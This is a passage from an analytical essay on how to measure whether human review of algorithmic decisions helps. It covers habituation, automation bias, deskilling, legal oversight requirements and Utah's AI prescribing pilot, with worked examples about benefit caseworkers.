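Wang and Baiocchi define four effects for trials in which people decide cases with or without an algorithm's recommendation. Y(past, now) is the outcome of a case, where "past" is whether the person deciding it saw recommendations on all their earlier cases or on none, and "now" is whether they see one on this case. Y is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, so a positive effect is an improvement.

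- Global effect = E[Y(seen, seen) − Y(unseen, unseen)]
- Immediate effect = E[Y(unseen, seen) − Y(unseen, unseen)]
- Habituation effect = E[Y(seen, seen) − Y(unseen, seen)]
- Skilling effect = E[Y(seen, unseen) − Y(unseen, unseen)]

When we add the immediate and habituation effects, Y(unseen, seen) cancels and leaves the global effect:

global = immediate + habituation

In the example, the effect in month six is 4 − 2 = 2 points. This uses the first month's 4 points as the immediate effect in month six, which is correct only if the caseworkers' exposure is the only thing that has changed. Suppose the claims have also become harder, so that a caseworker who started reviewing in month six would catch 50% of the errors. The immediate effect in that month is then 3 points and habituation is −1 point. The harder claims cause the other point of the decline, which retraining the caseworkers wouldn't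 recover.

The signs of the two parts can suggest a remedy. If an algorithm does harm at first but habituation is positive, people are learning to use it, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest letting them practise in realistic training sessions first. If it helps at first but habituation is negative, people may be deferring to it too much or starting to ignore it. The effects alone don't show which, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews. In human review, the log would also help, because overrides fall as deference grows and rise as distrust grows.

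Growing deference isn't always harmful, because caseworkers who override less often should also introduce fewer errors. If introduced errors in the example had fallen by a third, as capture did, the effect in month six would be 2.7 points instead of 2. The used-car judges in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, for example, would have gained from deferring more.

### From showing an algorithm to reviewing one

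A trial of human review differs from the trials that Wang and Baiocchi consider because no person decides the cases in the automated-only arm, so the comparisons change.

| Effect | Comparison in month six of a trial of human review |
|---|---|
| Global | Caseworkers who have reviewed since month one, against outputs that stand |
| Immediate | Caseworkers who are new to the algorithm, against outputs that stand |
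| Habituation | Caseworkers who have reviewed since month one, against caseworkers who are new to it |
| Skilling | No direct equivalent |

The first three effects carry over well to review policies, and the immediate and habituation effects still add up to the global one. The skilling effect doesn't carry over, because it concerns how people decide once they lose the algorithm. If an agency withdraws review from a claim, the algorithm's output stands, regardless of how the caseworkers have spent the past six months. The closest useful question is how well long-serving reviewers decide claims from scratch, compared with colleagues who never stopped doing so. The answer matters if the software fails, or if the reviewers also staff the appeals desk or the panel that sets reference answers.

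Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays fixed. If an agency retrains it on caseworkers' corrections, its outputs improve in both arms, leaving fewer errors to catch. The effect of review then shrinks even if the caseworkers are just as careful as before.

The number of outputs each reviewer sees can also differ between the trial and the full policy. When half the claims go to review, each caseworker sees half as many outputs as they would under full review with the same staff. If habituation depends on the number of outputs seen, the sixth month of the trial corresponds to the third month of full review, when capture in the example would still be 52%.

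### Designs that measure habituation

Few researchers have looked for these changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026, and found that only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with exposure or persisted after the assistance ended. They used an AI tool to find the papers and extract the data, and corrected its coding of this item in 36 cases. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, who each made 28 decisions. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used invented cases. Most published results therefore describe people who are new to the algorithm.

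In 52 of the trials, researchers randomized individual decisions, so the same person usually worked with the algorithm on some cases and without it on others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the estimate of the global effect. In one of their models, people become more likely to agree with the algorithm the more they see it. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time and full exposure would eventually raise agreement by 10 percentage points, seeing it on half of cases raises agreement by only 5 points. Each extra point of agreement improves accuracy by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, so a long trial understates the global effect by 4 points.

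In Wang and Baiocchi's model of automation bias, people are equally likely to follow right and wrong recommendations, so the bias improves decisions by making people follow a good algorithm more often. In their model of alert fatigue, people trust the algorithm less after seeing it make mistakes, and randomizing individual decisions overstates the effect.

Their alternative is a "stepped double wedge". Researchers randomly assign some people to use the algorithm throughout and others never to use it. Of the rest, some start using it at staggered times, and others use it from the beginning and stop at staggered times. In any month, comparing long-standing users with people who have just started gives the habituation effect, and comparing people who have just stopped with people who never used it gives the skilling effect. Because everyone in a comparison decides cases in the same month, harder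 cases or a new law affect both groups.

An agency could run a simpler trial by choosing at random which caseworkers begin reviewing in month one and which begin in month six, then randomly dividing the month-six claims between the two groups. The difference in final error rates would be the habituation effect. Precision depends mainly on the number of caseworkers. If their capture rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, comparing ten long-serving reviewers with ten newcomers has a margin of error of about 14 points, even if a panel judges thousands of claims. The agency would detect a 20-point fall in capture but could easily miss a 10-point one.

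The full double wedge needs even more people. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias with moderate habituation, it estimated the average global effect more accurately than randomizing individual decisions only when there were more than about 833 decision-makers, and few review desks have that many.

### How other cases' assignments affect a decision

Raji and Liu describe how a judge's response to an algorithm might change from one case to the next. They define responsiveness as the probability that the judge follows the algorithm's recommendation when it differs from what the judge would otherwise have decided. In simple versions of their three models, b is the judge's starting responsiveness and a is a positive number:

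- Exposure: responsiveness = b + a × share of past cases in which the judge saw a prediction
- Capacity: responsiveness = b − a × share of past cases in which the judge saw a "high risk" prediction
- Trust: responsiveness = b − a × share of past cases in which the judge saw a prediction that proved wrong

In the exposure model, a judge who rarely sees predictions sticks to familiar habits. Let b be 0.2 and a be 0.4, and suppose the judge would release defendant 101 but the algorithm recommends bail. If the judge saw predictions in 50 of the first 100 cases, chosen by lottery, the judge imposes bail with probability 0.40. If the judge saw them in 60, the probability is 0.44. Defendant 101's own assignment is the same both times, so the difference comes entirely from other defendants' assignments.

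The same happens in the other two models, because the lottery determines how many "high risk" predictions and mistakes the judge has seen. Raji and Liu prove that interference arises whenever the judge's responsiveness consistently rises or falls with past assignments, as long as the judge and the algorithm sometimes disagree.

A trial that shows predictions in half the cases underestimates the effect of full use under the exposure model and overestimates it under the capacity model. Suppose that following every recommendation would increase the share of defendants who get bail by 25 percentage points. In the exposure model, responsiveness is 0.4 in the trial and 0.6 under full use, so the effect is 10 points in the trial and 15 under full use. In the capacity model, with b at 0.5, a still at 0.4 and 30% of predictions "high risk", the effect is 11 points in the trial and 9.5 under full use.

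The trust model requires the judge to learn quickly whether a prediction was right. Raji and Liu acknowledge that this requirement doesn't suit bail decisions, because of the selective labels problem.

A simulation of the models used data from the Dane County trial of bail risk scores. Changing how the lottery distributed the score among the simulated judges changed the estimated effect on decisions up to tenfold for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulation assumes that judges respond as the models specify, so it can't show that real judges do.

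In human review, responsiveness is a caseworker's willingness to keep an output they would have decided differently. Under the trust model, the routing rule affects capture. In the running example, 10% of the outputs caseworkers see are wrong when they read every claim, and 30% are wrong when they read only flagged claims. Reading only flagged claims should make them more suspicious, so they catch a larger share of the errors they see but overturn correct outputs more often.

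The frequency of errors can change the share that reviewers catch, even if their trust stays the same. Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed a larger share of cancers when cancer was rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues report a similar pattern in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), where students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

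Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. The platform mixed in cells with known answers and gave people feedback on those. When half of the cells with known answers were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancers among the unlabelled cells. An agency that plants known errors among its claims and gives caseworkers feedback may therefore change the capture rate it is trying to measure.

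Having more reviewers vote doesn't help if each one misses most errors. In the 10% condition, majority votes by seven students missed more cancers than individual students did. If three caseworkers each catch 40% of errors independently and the majority decides, the group catches only 35%.

### The Dane County test

The most direct evidence against interference comes from the Dane County trial. Using data from 1,891 cases heard on 274 dates, Imai and colleagues tested whether showing the judge scores on one hearing date affected decisions on the next. They kept the real assignments for every second date and repeatedly redrew those for the dates in between by simulated coin flips. If earlier scores influenced later decisions, the real assignments should have predicted those decisions better than most of the simulated ones did, but they did not (p = 0.71).

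This test could easily miss a substantial effect, and Imai and colleagues themselves advise caution. In their simulations, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only when showing scores in all of the previous date's cases, instead of none, multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by 2.72. About a quarter of the arrestees had to pay cash bail, so an effect of this size would raise that share to nearly half. Each date had about seven cases, and the researchers didn't know their order, so the judge could have carried an impression from one hearing to the next without the test detecting it.

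Raji and Liu raise a more basic objection. In their models, responsiveness depends on the average share of cases with a score. After enough cases, that average settles near one half, so responsiveness stops changing. The simulated assignments also show scores in about half the cases, so comparing them with the real ones can't show what the judge would do after seeing scores in every case. The objection seems right. The test is evidence against large day-to-day swings, but it wouldn't detect a habit the judge had already settled into.

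Testing for this sort of interference requires judges who see scores in different shares of their cases. The trial had only one judge, who saw scores in a single share of cases, so more cases of the same kind wouldn't help much.

### Automation bias among professionals

Recent experiments show that professionals often give up correct judgements when an algorithm is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

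In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these cases (65%). When they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The researchers didn't randomize how convincing the citations looked, and the questions with misleading citations may simply have been harder.

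The published counts also show how the physicians would have done as reviewers. The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, a capture rate of 34%, but gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right. Their final answers were therefore less accurate than the AI's, with a net correction of −4.9 points. The experiment supports giving physicians an AI's advice but counts against having them review its answers, at least on multiple-choice questions where they can't examine a patient.

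In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and judged whether it was above 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed 38 correct judgements to incorrect ones after wrong advice and corrected 29 after correct advice. The paper divides the 38 by all 560 assessments to report an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the advice was right in some of those assessments, so the experts must have yielded to wrong advice more often than that. Time pressure didn't change how often they yielded, although it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

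Experienced reviewers may be less swayed by an AI's false findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the figures are imprecise, but the pattern matches Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment.

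These short experiments provide little evidence about habituation, because a physician who answers 16 questions has no time to become complacent or to learn when the AI is unreliable.

### Evidence of skill loss

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI for spotting polyps. Their paper, *Augmentation or erosion?*, compares 1,443 colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of those done in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of those done in the three months after.

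Nobody randomized the timing, so other changes could explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

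*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The study followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar AI. The table shows the share of procedures in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
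|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither the experienced nor the inexperienced doctors did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using the AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a small loss remains possible. The Polish estimate was 0.69, but it was for a different measure and also had a wide interval (0.53 to 0.89).

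Everyone in the Norwegian study went through the phases in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from ordinary changes over time. Three of the inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Measuring the skilling effect requires a group that never used the AI during the same months, and neither colonoscopy study had one.

Randomized experiments on learners do have such a group, but their results conflict. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems. The researchers gave a random 191 of them an AI assistant, then removed it without warning. Those who had used it did worse than the others on three further problems. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports no significant loss from access to an AI assistant, although participants who more often asked it for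 complete answers did worse later. This could be because weaker learners ask for more answers. Both results are also hard to apply to caseworkers who had decided claims for years before they had the algorithm.

### Does adaptation belong in the effect?

There is a good case for counting adaptation as part of the policy. Caseworkers who grow complacent during a trial will probably do so afterwards too, and their complacency will affect the decisions claimants receive. This is the reasoning behind the treatment-policy strategy in drug trials. On this view, the 2 points in month six are the best guide to what the agency will get if it runs the desk the same way.

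Complacency may, however, result from how the agency runs the desk. If the agency drops review because the effect has fallen to 2 points, it may lose a safeguard whose effect better management could have kept at 4 points. Epping and colleagues' experiment supports this objection, because changing the feedback alone reduced misses.

But the immediate effect describes new reviewers, whose alertness may be impossible to preserve, so it doesn't measure what better management would achieve. Suppose the agency moves caseworkers from review to other work after two months and brings them back later. If each return restored their capture rate to 60%, the rate would average 58%, and review would lower the error rate by 3.8 points. None of these studies tested whether a break restores the capture rate, and frequent moves would have drawbacks.

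Rotation is a different policy with its own pathway effect, which the agency can measure by randomly assigning some caseworkers to rotate and others to stay, then comparing their results in the same later months. Until it does, the 2 points apply only to the desk as it runs now, though the 4 points are a reason to try running it differently.

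## Which decisions each measure can support

The pathway effect is the best guide to whether an agency should keep its review desk. A log of the errors reviewers catch, miss and introduce can't show whether claimants are better off, but it can help the agency find which faults in the algorithm to fix, which the pathway effect can't do. Most decisions about review need one of these measures far more than the other, and some need evidence that neither provides.

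### Keeping, staffing and targeting review

To decide whether to keep review, an agency should compare outcomes with and without it, at the review share and staffing it plans to use. In the running example, 1,000 reviewer hours prevent a net 300 wrong decisions, or one for every 3.3 hours. Dividing the same hours by the 500 caught errors gives only 2 hours per error, because that count leaves out the 200 decisions that caseworkers changed from right to wrong. Neither figure includes the harm from delay, so the agency also needs the pathway effect on an outcome such as rent arrears.

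Staffing decisions depend on what extra hours achieve. Suppose the agency tries 1,200 hours of review and prevents 320 wrong decisions. That averages 3.75 hours per wrong decision prevented, but the last 200 hours prevented only 20, or one per 10 hours. A trial of review against no review doesn't show this difference. The agency has to compare staffing levels, preferably by assigning them at random, since the same staff can prevent fewer wrong decisions by reviewing all claims than by reviewing half of them.

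Reviewers may be no better than the algorithm at the cases it most often gets wrong, so an agency can't choose which cases to flag from the algorithm's error rate alone. For example, the algorithm might make more errors on claims involving foreign income than on claims with a missing payslip, but reviewers might make just as many errors on the foreign-income claims.

| Type of claim | Algorithm's errors | Caught | Introduced | Wrong decisions prevented |
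|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign income | 300 | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Missing payslip | 100 | 80 | 10 | 70 |

A rule based on error rates would flag the foreign income claims, where review does slight harm. The agency should instead flag the claims with missing payslips, which a caseworker can resolve by phoning the employer. To learn which claims to flag, the agency needs to measure the effect of review on each type of claim, including types it doesn't currently flag, so it has to send a random sample of unflagged claims to caseworkers. Zalando's forecast partly separated managers' useful price changes from their poor ones, which shows that such targeting is sometimes possible.

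### Repairing the algorithm and appraising reviewers

Engineers who want to improve the algorithm need to know about all its errors, including those that reviewers missed. The trial's 3-point effect in the running example would be the same whatever faults caused the errors. Suppose 400 of the 500 caught errors are misread payslips, and 450 of the 500 missed errors are miscalculated expenses for the self-employed. Payslips would dominate a list of caseworkers' corrections, but fixing the payslip fault would still leave about 700 wrong decisions in the review arm, because caseworkers already correct those errors. Fixing the expenses fault would reduce the number to about 260. The payslip repair would still save caseworkers time and help any claims that nobody reviews.

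Deciding how to train caseworkers also requires separate counts of the errors they miss and the correct decisions they change to wrong ones. If they miss half the errors, they may need more time or better information, but if they change many correct decisions, they may have misunderstood a rule.

To appraise individual caseworkers, an agency should compare their capture and introduced-error rates on randomly allocated claims, with similar time per claim. A raw count of catches favors caseworkers who happen to receive more algorithmic errors, and a bonus for each catch would encourage them to override every output that looks doubtful. Even rates measured on randomly allocated claims are imprecise for one person. A caseworker who reviews 500 claims will see about 50 algorithmic errors, so a capture rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The panel would have to judge all 500 claims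 to produce that estimate. Such rates can identify a caseworker who catches almost nothing, but they are too imprecise to fairly rank caseworkers whose rates are near the average.

### Telling the public what review prevented

From the log, the agency can say that caseworkers corrected 500 wrong outputs before they took effect. It can't say that "human review prevented 500 errors", because caseworkers also introduced 200 errors. That leaves a net reduction of 300 wrong decisions, some of which might have been corrected on appeal anyway. With only the trial, the agency can say that review reduced wrong first decisions by about 300 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from about 220 to 380. It can't say how many errors caseworkers caught, because the trial's error rates are consistent with any number from 300 to 1,000.

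| Decision | Evidence that answers it | Evidence that misleads | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or end review | Pathway effect on outcomes that matter, and cost | Number of caught errors | Leaves out introduced errors and delay |
| Set staffing | Difference in outcomes between staffing levels | Average benefit per reviewer hour | Extra hours may achieve less |
| Choose which cases to flag | Effect of review within each type of case | Algorithm's error rate alone | Reviewers may not be able to correct those errors |
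| Repair the algorithm | All errors, caught and missed, by cause | List of overrides | Omits the errors nobody noticed |
| Train or appraise reviewers | Capture and introduced-error rates on comparable cases | Override rate or raw count of catches | Depends on which outputs each reviewer sees |
| Say how many errors review prevented | Net correction, with caught and introduced errors stated separately | Number of overrides | Some overrides make decisions worse |
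| Show that legally required oversight works | Records of who considered each case, with what authority and time, plus tests of whether they can spot errors | Pathway effect alone | An average can improve although some cases get no real review |

### Is the pathway effect all that matters for adoption?

There is a simple argument that an agency deciding whether to adopt review can ignore the count of caught errors altogether.

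1. The agency should choose between policies by their consequences for the people affected and for its budget.
2. Catching an error matters only because of its consequences, such as a claimant getting the right payment.
3. A well-designed trial measures those consequences, at the scale on which the agency will run the policy.
4. The agency can put gains and losses on one scale and add them up across people.
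5. So once it knows the pathway effect and the cost, the number of caught errors gives it no further reason to adopt or reject review.

Suppose two review desks with the same costs and delays each review 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 were initially decided wrongly. One desk catches 300 errors and introduces none, while the other catches all 1,000 and introduces 700, so both leave 700 wrong decisions. If claimants do equally well under both, the agency seems to have little reason to pay more for the desk that catches more errors. It might prefer that desk because training could reduce the errors it introduces, but that would be a reason to develop a different policy rather than a benefit of the current one.

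The third premise often fails, because a six-month pilot with half the claims may not predict what happens in later years. That is a reason to run a better trial, but the objections below would apply even to a perfect one.

**Review can reduce errors overall but increase them for some groups.** Suppose 1,000 of the claims in each arm come from recent immigrants, and the algorithm is wrong on 100 of them. Caseworkers correct 50 of those errors, but they misunderstand unfamiliar documents and change 150 correct decisions to wrong ones, so the error rate among immigrants doubles from 10% to 20%. Among everyone else it falls from 10% to about 5.6%. The overall error rate still falls by 3 points, but few people would decide whether to adopt the review policy from that figure alone.

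A defender of the argument can accept this objection without needing a count of the errors reviewers catch. If the agency records immigration status before the lottery, the trial identifies the effect among immigrants separately, and the agency can refuse any policy that harms them. Answering the objection then requires more pathway effects, one for each group that matters.

This reply doesn't work for someone who thinks that spoiling a right decision is worse than failing to correct a wrong one. If an introduced error counts twice as much as a missed one, the running example gives 500 − 2 × 200 = 100 points in favour of review. At more than 2.5 times as much, review does more harm than good. With a weight of 2, the trial's error rates alone are consistent with anything from 300 points in favour to 400 against, so the agency would need the log. Whether the extra weight is justified is a moral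 question. A claimant who can't pay the rent suffers equally whoever made the mistake, but an official who overturns a correct approval has caused the harm rather than failed to prevent it.

**Rare disasters have little effect on an average.** Suppose the algorithm wrongly stops payments to four severely ill claimants in every 10,000, and caseworkers catch three of these errors. Catching them may be the best reason to have a review desk, but it contributes only 0.03 points to the 3-point effect. In principle, researchers could choose an outcome that gives each such error a weight of 500, so that the average reflects its seriousness. But a trial would still need about 44,000 claims per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from four such errors per 10,000 claims to one.

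The log is better evidence here. For each of the three claimants, the agency knows which output would have taken effect and that a caseworker changed it. It doesn't need a statistical comparison to learn that review prevented three wrongful stoppages, though it should also search for any that caseworkers caused. Three events are too few to predict the long-run rate reliably, which could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 per 10,000. Planting realistic severe errors would show more quickly how often caseworkers spot them.

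The objection therefore weakens the argument's conclusion but not its aim. An agency that cares only about consequences can still rely on caught errors to learn about consequences too rare for a trial to measure.

### When the law requires a human

A claimant with a legal right to human intervention keeps that right even if review makes decisions worse on average. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, except when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

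Some reasons for requiring human review have little to do with error rates. Green describes the view that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context, and cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanizing. But review does little for an applicant's dignity if the manager only glances at a red label before rejecting them.

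A defender of the pathway effect can reply that the law rules out some automation, but the agency can still use trials to compare lawful ways of involving people, such as a short check of every claim or a long interview for claimants who ask for one. If every lawful form of review makes decisions worse, the agency has a reason to improve the review or stop automating those decisions, but not to withdraw the right to human review. This reply seems correct, and it limits the argument to choices the law leaves open.

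The pathway effect is weak evidence that the agency has complied with Article 22. The review arm might have fewer wrong decisions because claimants filled in their forms more carefully, even though caseworkers skipped 40% of the files. Many caught errors would show that some caseworkers used their authority, but not that anyone considered the other claims. A small number of overrides does not prove that caseworkers are rubber-stamping, because the algorithm may rarely be wrong. For Article 22, the agency needs records of individual decisions showing that someone with the power to change the output considered the case before the output took effect.

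Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimizing risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the system. Tests with realistic planted errors and drills in which staff have to halt the system are useful evidence of these abilities. A fall in the average error rate is relevant to the aim of reducing risks, but it doesn't show that the risk to a particular right has fallen.

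The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to as late as December 2027 for many of them, and rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. An agency therefore has to check the wording and date in force for its system.

Other laws call for different evidence. In Green's survey, Canada required a human to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk systems. An agency can demonstrate compliance by showing who decided. Washington State allowed some uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions received "meaningful human review", and a signature alone wouldn't show that the review was meaningful.

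### The same debate over medical tests

Medical researchers have a similar choice when they evaluate a diagnostic test. They can measure its accuracy, which is like counting the errors reviewers catch and introduce. Or they can randomize patients between tests and follow their health, which is like measuring the effect of the review policy.

*When Is Measuring Sensitivity and Specificity Sufficient to Evaluate a Diagnostic Test, and When Do We Need Randomized Trials?* (Lord, Irwig and Simes, 2006) proposes a rule for choosing between accuracy studies and randomized trials. If a new test detects the same cases as the old one but is safer or raises fewer false alarms, accuracy studies are enough, because earlier trials have shown that treating those cases helps. A more sensitive test finds extra cases, which may be milder or respond differently to treatment. Doctors then need a randomized trial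 of treatment in those cases, unless they have good reason to believe the extra cases are of the same kind or would respond in the same way.

The rule also applies fairly well to human review. When a caseworker corrects a wrongful refusal of rent support, the agency has a good idea of what the payment will do, so a count of corrections is useful evidence of benefit. But when reviewers at a child-protection hotline identify families the algorithm missed, nobody may know whether investigating those families protects the children. A count of those families wouldn't show that review made any child safer.

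Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012) warned in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* that doctors and patients assume diagnostic tests are effective, although researchers rarely run the trials that could confirm it. But Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues (2017), who reviewed the methods of published trials in *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias*, cautioned that the complexity of these trials makes them very hard to run. They can be run badly, so a trial isn't necessarily better evidence than a good accuracy study.

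Ferrante di Ruffano, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, examined seven organizations that advise health services on which tests to adopt and have detailed guidance on tests. All seven regard accuracy alone as insufficient and prefer studies that compare patients' health after different tests. Five warn that such trials are uncommon, and the organizations disagree on what to do without one. Germany's institute may commission new research, while those in Britain, the United States and Australia, among others, use "evidence linkage", in which analysts combine a test's accuracy with separate evidence about what happens after each result.

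An agency could do the same with its log. In the earlier arrears example, each 100 caught errors kept 24 claimants out of arrears, each 100 introduced errors pushed 20 in, and delay pushed in 0.6 of every 100 claimants reviewed. If the agency had learned these rates from other studies, it could calculate

(500 × 0.24) − (200 × 0.20) − (10,000 × 0.006) = 20 fewer claimants in arrears

That matches the true effect, which the trial was too small to detect. But if the analyst forgot about delay, the estimate would be 80, four times too high. Linked evidence can be more precise than a trial, but it includes only the channels the analyst thought of. For medical tests, Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues mention channels that accuracy studies don't measure, such as faster diagnosis, lower anxiety and easier access to care.

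### What happens when the algorithm improves

Evidence about review also goes out of date. Let e be the algorithm's error rate, c the capture rate and f the introduced-error rate. Then

net correction = (e × c) − ((1 − e) × f)

With the better algorithm described earlier, which is wrong on only 2% of claims, review does more harm than good if caseworkers catch and introduce errors at the same rates as before. The table shows the results for 10,000 claims.

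| | Algorithm wrong on 10% | Algorithm wrong on 5% | Algorithm wrong on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 500 | 250 | 100 |
| Errors introduced | 200 | 211 | 218 |
| Override rate | 7% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| Capture rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Net correction | 3 points | 0.4 points | −1.2 points |

Review stops reducing errors when the algorithm's error rate falls below about 4.3%. If the algorithm is wrong in 2% of cases, caseworkers raise the error rate to 3.2%. A manager would see the override rate fall by more than half as the algorithm improved, and might think that caseworkers were interfering less, even though they were changing slightly more correct decisions to wrong ones than before.

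The effect on arrears worsens faster, because delay does as much harm as it did with the old algorithm. At the rates in the arrears example, the errors reviewers catch now keep 24 claimants out of arrears, but the errors they introduce put 44 into arrears and delay puts in another 60. Review now puts a net 80 claimants into arrears, whereas it previously kept a net 20 out.

The log can be used to forecast the effect of reviewing the new algorithm before it goes live. The original trial can't, because its 3-point effect is consistent with more than one pattern of reviewer behavior. If caseworkers catch 30% of errors and introduce none, reviewing the better algorithm would still gain 0.6 points. If they catch every error but make 7.8% of correct outputs wrong, review would lose 5.6 points.

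Forecasts from the log can also be wrong, because the capture rate may not stay at 50%. If the new algorithm fixes the errors that caseworkers found easy to catch, they might catch none of the remaining 200, and net correction would be −2.2 points. Caseworkers might also learn to trust the better algorithm and override it less. Net correction would be about zero if they still caught half of the errors but spoiled only 1% of right outputs. The agency should therefore check again after the change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 1.2 points, it would need reference answers for about 1,800 reviewed claims.

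*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) provides some evidence on what people add to stronger models. Merali randomly gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 language models or no AI. Their tasks, such as analysing an experiment or evaluating a vendor's contract, took about 26 minutes on average, and experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. On tasks that didn't require other software, the average grade was 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it.

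Merali also had graders mark answers that the models had produced alone. The scores of these answers rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best models averaged over 6. But the people who used the models scored around 4.35, with no detectable improvement as the models got stronger (p ≈ 0.85). People using weak models scored higher than those models did alone (3.3 to 3.7), while people using the strongest models scored up to about 1.7 points lower than those models did alone. Merali concludes that people lower the quality of the best models' work towards their own level.

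That pattern resembles the table above, but this wasn't a trial of human review. Participants used a chatbot to do a task and weren't given a finished answer scoring 6 to check. The AI-only answers came from a separate exercise. A reviewer can leave a good output intact by doing nothing, but these participants had to produce something to submit. They may also have asked the chatbot for help with only part of a task, or stopped once the work seemed good enough, since the basic payment of $15 didn't depend on how long they spent. Errors caught or introduced weren't counted. The experiment supports the prediction that human involvement becomes less valuable as models improve, but an agency can't use its grades to estimate how much harm a reviewer would do.

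Keeping the algorithm's output by default doesn't fully prevent reviewers from doing harm either. Sele and Chugunova's participants were free to leave the recommendations alone, but they still did slight harm.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has approved a pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The company, Nolla Health, offers only topical treatments to adults and excludes severe acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot ends in October 2027.

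ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. Then, up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system refers to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology instead describes one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last. To move to the next stage, the company must get the state's written approval and meet targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

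Counts from the first stage can justify stopping if physicians keep finding dangerous prescriptions. They can also support a cautious move to the second stage, since the drugs are low-risk and physicians will still check each case. But high agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because a physician who approved everything without reading would produce 100% agreement. Complacency therefore makes the agreement target easier to meet. The counts would be more informative if physicians wrote their own prescription before seeing the system's, and if a separate panel judged the disagreements and a sample of the agreements.

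The samples are also small. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the long-run agreement rate could be from about 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Physicians had also approved all of those prescriptions, which may be why no serious adverse events occurred.

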